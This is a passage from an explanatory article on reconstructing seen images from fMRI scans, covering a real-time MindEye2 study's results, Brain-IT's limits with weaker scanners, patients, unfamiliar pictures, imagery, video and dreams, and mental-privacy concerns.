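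The sessions closely followed NSD's design, with the same timing and task, and each had 693 viewings. The researchers fine-tuned the decoder on 543 viewings of 481 pictures from the first session. They tested it on 50 other pictures, using scans from the second session, which was a separate visit.

They used a smaller version of MindEye2 without the branch that drafts the layout, and pretrained it on seven NSD participants. The cuts seem to have reduced performance only slightly. With one session of data from NSD participant 1, this version had a CLIP score of 78.8% and a PixCorr of 0.231, compared with 80.8% and 0.235 for the full MindEye2, although the test pictures were not the same.

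The last column of the table gives the share of scans for which the decoder picked the right picture out of 50, where guessing would succeed 2% of the time:

| Person and analysis | Viewings averaged | Delay | PixCorr | Inception | CLIP | Right picture out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSD participant 1 (7 tesla), offline | 3 | About a day | 0.231 | 85.9% | 78.8% | 100% |
| New person (3 tesla), offline | 3 | About a day | 0.160 | 75.9% | 75.4% | 90% |
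| NSD participant 1 (7 tesla), offline | 1 | About a day | 0.228 | 85.5% | 78.5% | 78% |
| New person (3 tesla), offline | 1 | About a day | 0.101 | 73.2% | 72.1% | 76% |
| New person, end of each run | 1 | 2.7 minutes | 0.052 | 68.9% | 65.0% | 66% |
| New person, slow real-time | 1 | 36 seconds | 0.062 | 68.6% | 63.7% | 58% |
| New person, fast real-time | 1 | 14.5 seconds | 0.088 | 64.6% | 62.9% | 36% |

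With offline analysis and three viewings per picture, the decoder did somewhat worse on the new person than on participant 1. The drop was larger for layout than for content as measured by CLIP, but the Inception score fell by ten points. The researchers warn against attributing the whole difference to the scanner, because each scanner was used on a different person. Small gaps in the last column mean little because there were only 50 test pictures, so the difference between 78% and 76% is one picture.

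Pretraining on NSD did help with the new person, even though the seven people in the pretraining data were scanned at 7 tesla and he was scanned at 3 tesla. When the researchers trained the decoder from scratch on his one session and tested it in the fast real-time setting, it picked the right picture 22% of the time (11 pictures), compared with 36% (18 pictures) after pretraining. That difference could partly be luck, but Alex(2) was also lower without pretraining, at 62.6% compared with 74.0%.

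These results are encouraging, but the researchers write that the reconstructed images "clearly lack a high degree of fidelity" and that one participant is too few to support claims about people in general.

#### Decoding within seconds

The team's main aim was speed. Ordinary analysis takes a day or so and can use everything the scanner recorded, including data recorded after the picture of interest was shown. A real-time system can use only the data recorded so far.

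The blood response takes about four to six seconds to peak, so the fast version waits 7.9 seconds after a picture appears. It then spends about 1.7 seconds correcting for head movement and estimating the response to that picture, and about five seconds decoding and generating the image. Waiting longer gives better estimates, partly because the statistical model can compare the response with responses to more of the other pictures. The benefit levels off at around 30 seconds.

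Most of the drop in the CLIP score comes from giving up the offline analysis. The score falls from 72.1% offline to 65.0% at the end of the run, and the shorter wait in the fast version lowers it by only another two points. Accuracy at picking the right picture depends much more on the wait, falling from 66% to 36% when the wait is shortened. By CLIP features, the right photograph would rank about 19th out of 50 in the fast version, compared with about 25th by guessing.

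The researchers showed reconstructions during an actual scan, but the scores come from later simulations in which they replayed the recorded data through different versions of the system.

One use for such a system is neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. Earlier studies mostly gave feedback on simple signals, such as the average activity of one brain region. A decoder could give more specific feedback, for example by showing people with depression how their perception of a picture exaggerates its negative features. According to Cailian Press, Kenneth Norman, one of the study's two senior authors, suggested in 2022 that a therapist could use neurofeedback to alert patients with depression or anxiety when their thoughts turn negative. The 2026 study didn't test a treatment.

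Neurofeedback may not need good reconstructions. When the fast version chose between two pictures, it was right 90.6% of the time. The researchers think this accuracy could be enough to train people to represent two pictures more similarly or more differently. They also cite studies in which people learned from feedback delayed by 20 to 40 seconds.

Brain-IT might do better, and the researchers mention that it transfers better from limited data and could replace MindEye2 in their system. It would probably be slower, because it makes each rough draft by adjusting a network for 2,000 steps. A real-time version might have to skip the draft, which would lose some of Brain-IT's advantage in layout.

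### Scanner strength

*Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* estimates that tens of thousands of hospitals and universities have 3-tesla scanners, while 7-tesla scanners are much less common. A method that requires a 7-tesla scanner is therefore of little use to most hospitals, even if it needs only an hour of data.

Brain-IT accepts any number of voxels, so its design doesn't tie it to a particular scanner. The voxels in the Princeton scans were 2 millimetres on a side instead of 1.8, so each one averages over about 37% more brain tissue. Brain-IT could still describe these larger voxels, but each is more likely to contain two groups of neurons with different preferences.

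Noise is probably the bigger problem. If the noise variance in a single viewing were twice as high in a weaker scanner as in NSD's, researchers would have to average six viewings instead of three to get equally reliable responses, and the one hour would become two. The actual difference in noise depends on the scanner, the voxel size and the person.

The Princeton results are consistent with this. Averaging three viewings instead of using one raised PixCorr from 0.101 to 0.160 for the new person, but only from 0.228 to 0.231 for participant 1. At least in this test, repetition helped the 3-tesla reconstructions much more.

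Brain-IT's encoder adapted well to people from older 3- and 4-tesla datasets, but Beliy and colleagues' one-hour decoding scores all come from 7-tesla scans. There is even less evidence for hospitals with 1.5-tesla scanners, since neither the encoder tests nor the Princeton study used one.

### Healthy volunteers and patients

The NSD participants were unusually good subjects because they were young and had been screened for strong brain responses and for keeping still. The published one-hour averages also leave out participant 8, whose responses were the hardest for the encoder to predict.

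The participants also had a lot of practice, since each spent at least 30 hours in the scanner over the course of the study. If Beliy and colleagues drew the one hour of data from all of a participant's sessions, much of it was recorded after that person had already done the task thousands of times.

Patients with severe brain injuries may not be able to keep still or look at a red dot, and Brain-IT relies heavily on both. Each voxel embedding describes one small cube of one person's brain, so if the head moves by two millimetres, the decoder applies the embedding to a neighbouring cube instead. Software can correct much of this, and the Princeton system realigned every new scan to the training session. But correction works less well when the head moves often or during a measurement.

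Eye movements cause a different problem. If the person looks at the left edge of a photograph, a voxel that normally responds to the centre responds to part of the left edge instead. Brain-IT learned from people who looked at the centre, so it would put things in the wrong place in the reconstructed image. Unrecorded eye movements during the adaptation hour would also make the embeddings less accurate.

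Damage to the visual cortex may be even harder to handle, though Brain-IT could probably tolerate some of it. If an injury destroyed a third of the voxels in a cluster, the Brain Token would average over the rest. BIT is already trained on incomplete data, since each training example leaves out most of a person's voxels.

But the model was rarely or never trained with an entire cluster missing, because the random selection usually leaves around 100 of a person's voxels in an average cluster. A patient with a large injury could have clusters with no working voxels at all, and the frozen layers might respond unpredictably to the missing or meaningless tokens. Stroke can also alter blood flow, which fMRI relies on, so the signal may be abnormal even where the neurons work normally.

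#### What would a reconstruction show about awareness?

A patient's reconstructions wouldn't have to be as good as the published ones to be medically useful. Suppose doctors show a patient 50 known photographs and have the decoder match each scan to one of them. Guessing would get about one right on average, and the chance of getting at least five right is about 0.3% if the guesses are independent. Five correct matches, or 10%, would be a very poor score in a decoding paper but fairly strong evidence that the patient's brain distinguishes the pictures.

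Judging reconstructions by eye would be much riskier, because the diffusion model always makes a plausible picture and a hopeful doctor or relative could easily see a resemblance.

Even a convincing match wouldn't prove awareness, because the visual cortex can respond to pictures that a person isn't consciously aware of. A failed match wouldn't rule out awareness either, since the patient might have been asleep, moved too much, or looked away. If the adaptation hour went badly, the decoder would fail no matter how aware the patient was during the test.

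Doctors would learn more from a patient who could change the reconstructed image on request, for example by picturing a face. That requires decoding mental images, which Brain-IT wasn't trained to do.

### Unfamiliar kinds of pictures

NSD's training and test photographs show the same kinds of things, which makes decoders seem better at generalising than they are, as Shirakawa and colleagues argued in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2025).

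According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Shirakawa and colleagues described the NSD pictures with CLIP text features, which represent what a picture is about, as a caption would. They grouped the pictures into clusters by these features and removed one cluster from training. They then tested the decoder on the removed cluster, so it had to reconstruct a kind of picture that it hadn't trained on.

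The decoders did worse on these pictures. The usual scores also overstated the decoders' performance, because two-way identification could stay above chance even when the reconstruction didn't contain the removed concept. For example, an empty brown field still looks more like a photograph of a zebra than a photograph of a bathroom.

Shirakawa and colleagues recommended changes to how researchers design datasets and choose the features that decoders predict. Those changes wouldn't directly help anyone who has already trained a decoder on NSD.

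Kim and colleagues agree with the diagnosis but object to parts of the test. Removing a cluster can leave some examples of the concept in the training set. For example, a photo of a kitchen with a dog in the corner may fall into a kitchen cluster, so it would remain after the dog cluster was removed. They also think researchers shouldn't use the same kind of features to choose the removed pictures and to score the results. Because the test removes pictures for one person at a time, it can't show whether a decoder learns a missing concept from other people.

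Their own concept-removal experiment dealt with these points, and Brain-IT still lost over a third of its object recall. So the main criticism still holds under a stricter test, although it applies less to Brain-IT than to the other decoders.

The Princeton researchers chose most of their pictures from NSD, so they changed the person and the scanner but not the kind of picture. They expect a decoder's performance to depend heavily on how closely the test conditions match those in training, including the task and how long each picture stays on screen.

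This matters for patients because the most useful pictures might be personal ones. A doctor might want to know whether a patient responds to a photograph of their daughter or their house. Brain-IT could perhaps reconstruct a woman in a garden, but CLIP features describe a picture in general terms, and the generator would produce a made-up face. A doctor who wants to know whether the patient's brain distinguishes the daughter from a stranger would do better to compare the two responses directly than to reconstruct either picture.

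A smaller problem is that NSD's test pictures appeared in the same sessions as the training pictures, and the blood response to one picture overlaps with the response to the next. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* notes that a test picture could leave traces in the estimated responses to the training pictures that followed it. The researchers don't expect this to inflate their results much, because the decoder never learns which test picture caused the traces. They also tested on a separate session, as would happen with a real newcomer.

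### Imagined pictures, videos and dreams

Imagining a giraffe activates some of the same visual areas as seeing one, so in principle a decoder trained on seen pictures could work on imagined ones. Researchers have tried this with fMRI, and in 2025 Kneeland and colleagues released NSD-Imagery, a benchmark dataset for testing vision decoders on mental imagery. Brain-IT's reconstruction scores are all for pictures people were looking at.

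Brain-IT would probably do worse on imagined pictures. Imagining something usually produces a weaker brain response than seeing it, which makes noise more of a problem. NSD's photographs also always filled the same square, whereas an imagined picture has no frame, so a giraffe could be any size and could drift around.

Training on imagined pictures would avoid this mismatch, but the examples are hard to collect. Researchers know exactly which photograph they showed someone, but they can only ask what someone imagined. A person asked to picture a beach may not be able to describe its colours or layout well enough to train a decoder.

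A description in words may be easier to get right than a picture. Scientific American reports on mind captioning, a technique that generates sentences about what a person is seeing or imagining from a recording of their brain activity. Sentences could be more practical than pictures for people who have lost their speech after a stroke, since they mainly need to communicate what they mean.

Video is harder because fMRI is slow. Irani points out that video changes dozens of times a second, while a scan takes about two seconds. At 25 frames a second, each scan spans about 50 frames. The response to a single moment also takes roughly 12 to 20 seconds to fade completely, so each scan contains traces of the last 300 to 500 frames.

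Video decoding is still possible, because neighbouring frames are usually similar. A decoder could recover that someone walked along a beach without recovering each step. The decoder NEURONS++ already reconstructs videos. But details that change quickly leave little trace in the signal, so they would have to come from the generator instead of the brain scan.

Dreams combine the difficulties of imagery and video, and the only way to check a decoded dream is to wake the sleeper and ask. Akst describes in *Decoding Dreams* how Yukiyasu Kamitani's lab in Kyoto woke people who were sleeping in an fMRI scanner. One participant recalled a place like a television studio, where a man ran from left to right and tumbled. The lab learned to predict visual imagery in dreams from scans like these.

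That is much less than playing back a dream. From a report like this, the researchers learn that the dream had a man and a studio in it, but not what the man looked like or where he was at each moment. Even if Brain-IT produced a detailed video from a sleeper's scan, nobody could check most of it. Scanning the person for 40 hours while they looked at photographs, instead of one, wouldn't solve this.

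### Mental privacy

Cutting the required scanning time from 40 hours to one removes an obstacle to misuse. It would be very hard to make an unwilling person return for 40 scans and look carefully at thousands of photographs, but an employer or a court could plausibly demand a single one-hour scan.

A 2017 article in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*, which Cailian Press summarises, discussed using brain imaging to detect lies by defendants, prisoners and potential jurors. According to the article, this might improve the justice system, but the technology could also serve unethical, coercive purposes. Lie detection is a different task from reconstructing pictures, so Brain-IT's results aren't evidence that it works.

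In *Reading Minds (Almost)*, d'Oleire Uquillas points out that the Princeton study's method still needs a large scanner and training data from the person being scanned. Nobody can use it on a passer-by. The person also has to lie still and look at several hundred pictures during the training hour, so an unwilling person can spoil the data by closing their eyes or moving their head. Zero-shot decoders don't need the training pictures, but they are much less accurate and still need scans of the person's brain.

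The privacy risk also depends on what the decoder reveals. When a person looks at a photograph in a scanner, whoever runs the scanner already knows which photograph it is. The reconstruction shows how much information about the photograph the scan contains, but it reveals nothing secret. The risk would be much greater if decoders could reveal what people imagine or remember, or whether they recognise a face they claim not to know. So for privacy, progress on mental imagery probably matters more than reducing the scan data needed from an hour to 15 minutes.

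Existing scans may be the more immediate concern. A person's voxel embeddings describe how their brain responds, and researchers could use them to decode other scans of the same person, including ones made for another purpose. Future decoders may also extract more from the same data. The NSD participants finished their scans years before Brain-IT existed, so nobody could have told them exactly what later systems could reconstruct.

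*Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* calls for researchers and companies to protect people's brain data, obtain informed consent and consider what kinds of mental content their methods might decode. Consent is especially hard to get from the patients Brain-IT might help most, because someone who can't speak or move can't easily agree to a scan or refuse one.

A decoder's errors could also harm people. A reconstruction looks like a photograph, so a judge or a relative may take it for a record of what someone saw, even though the image generator produced much of it.
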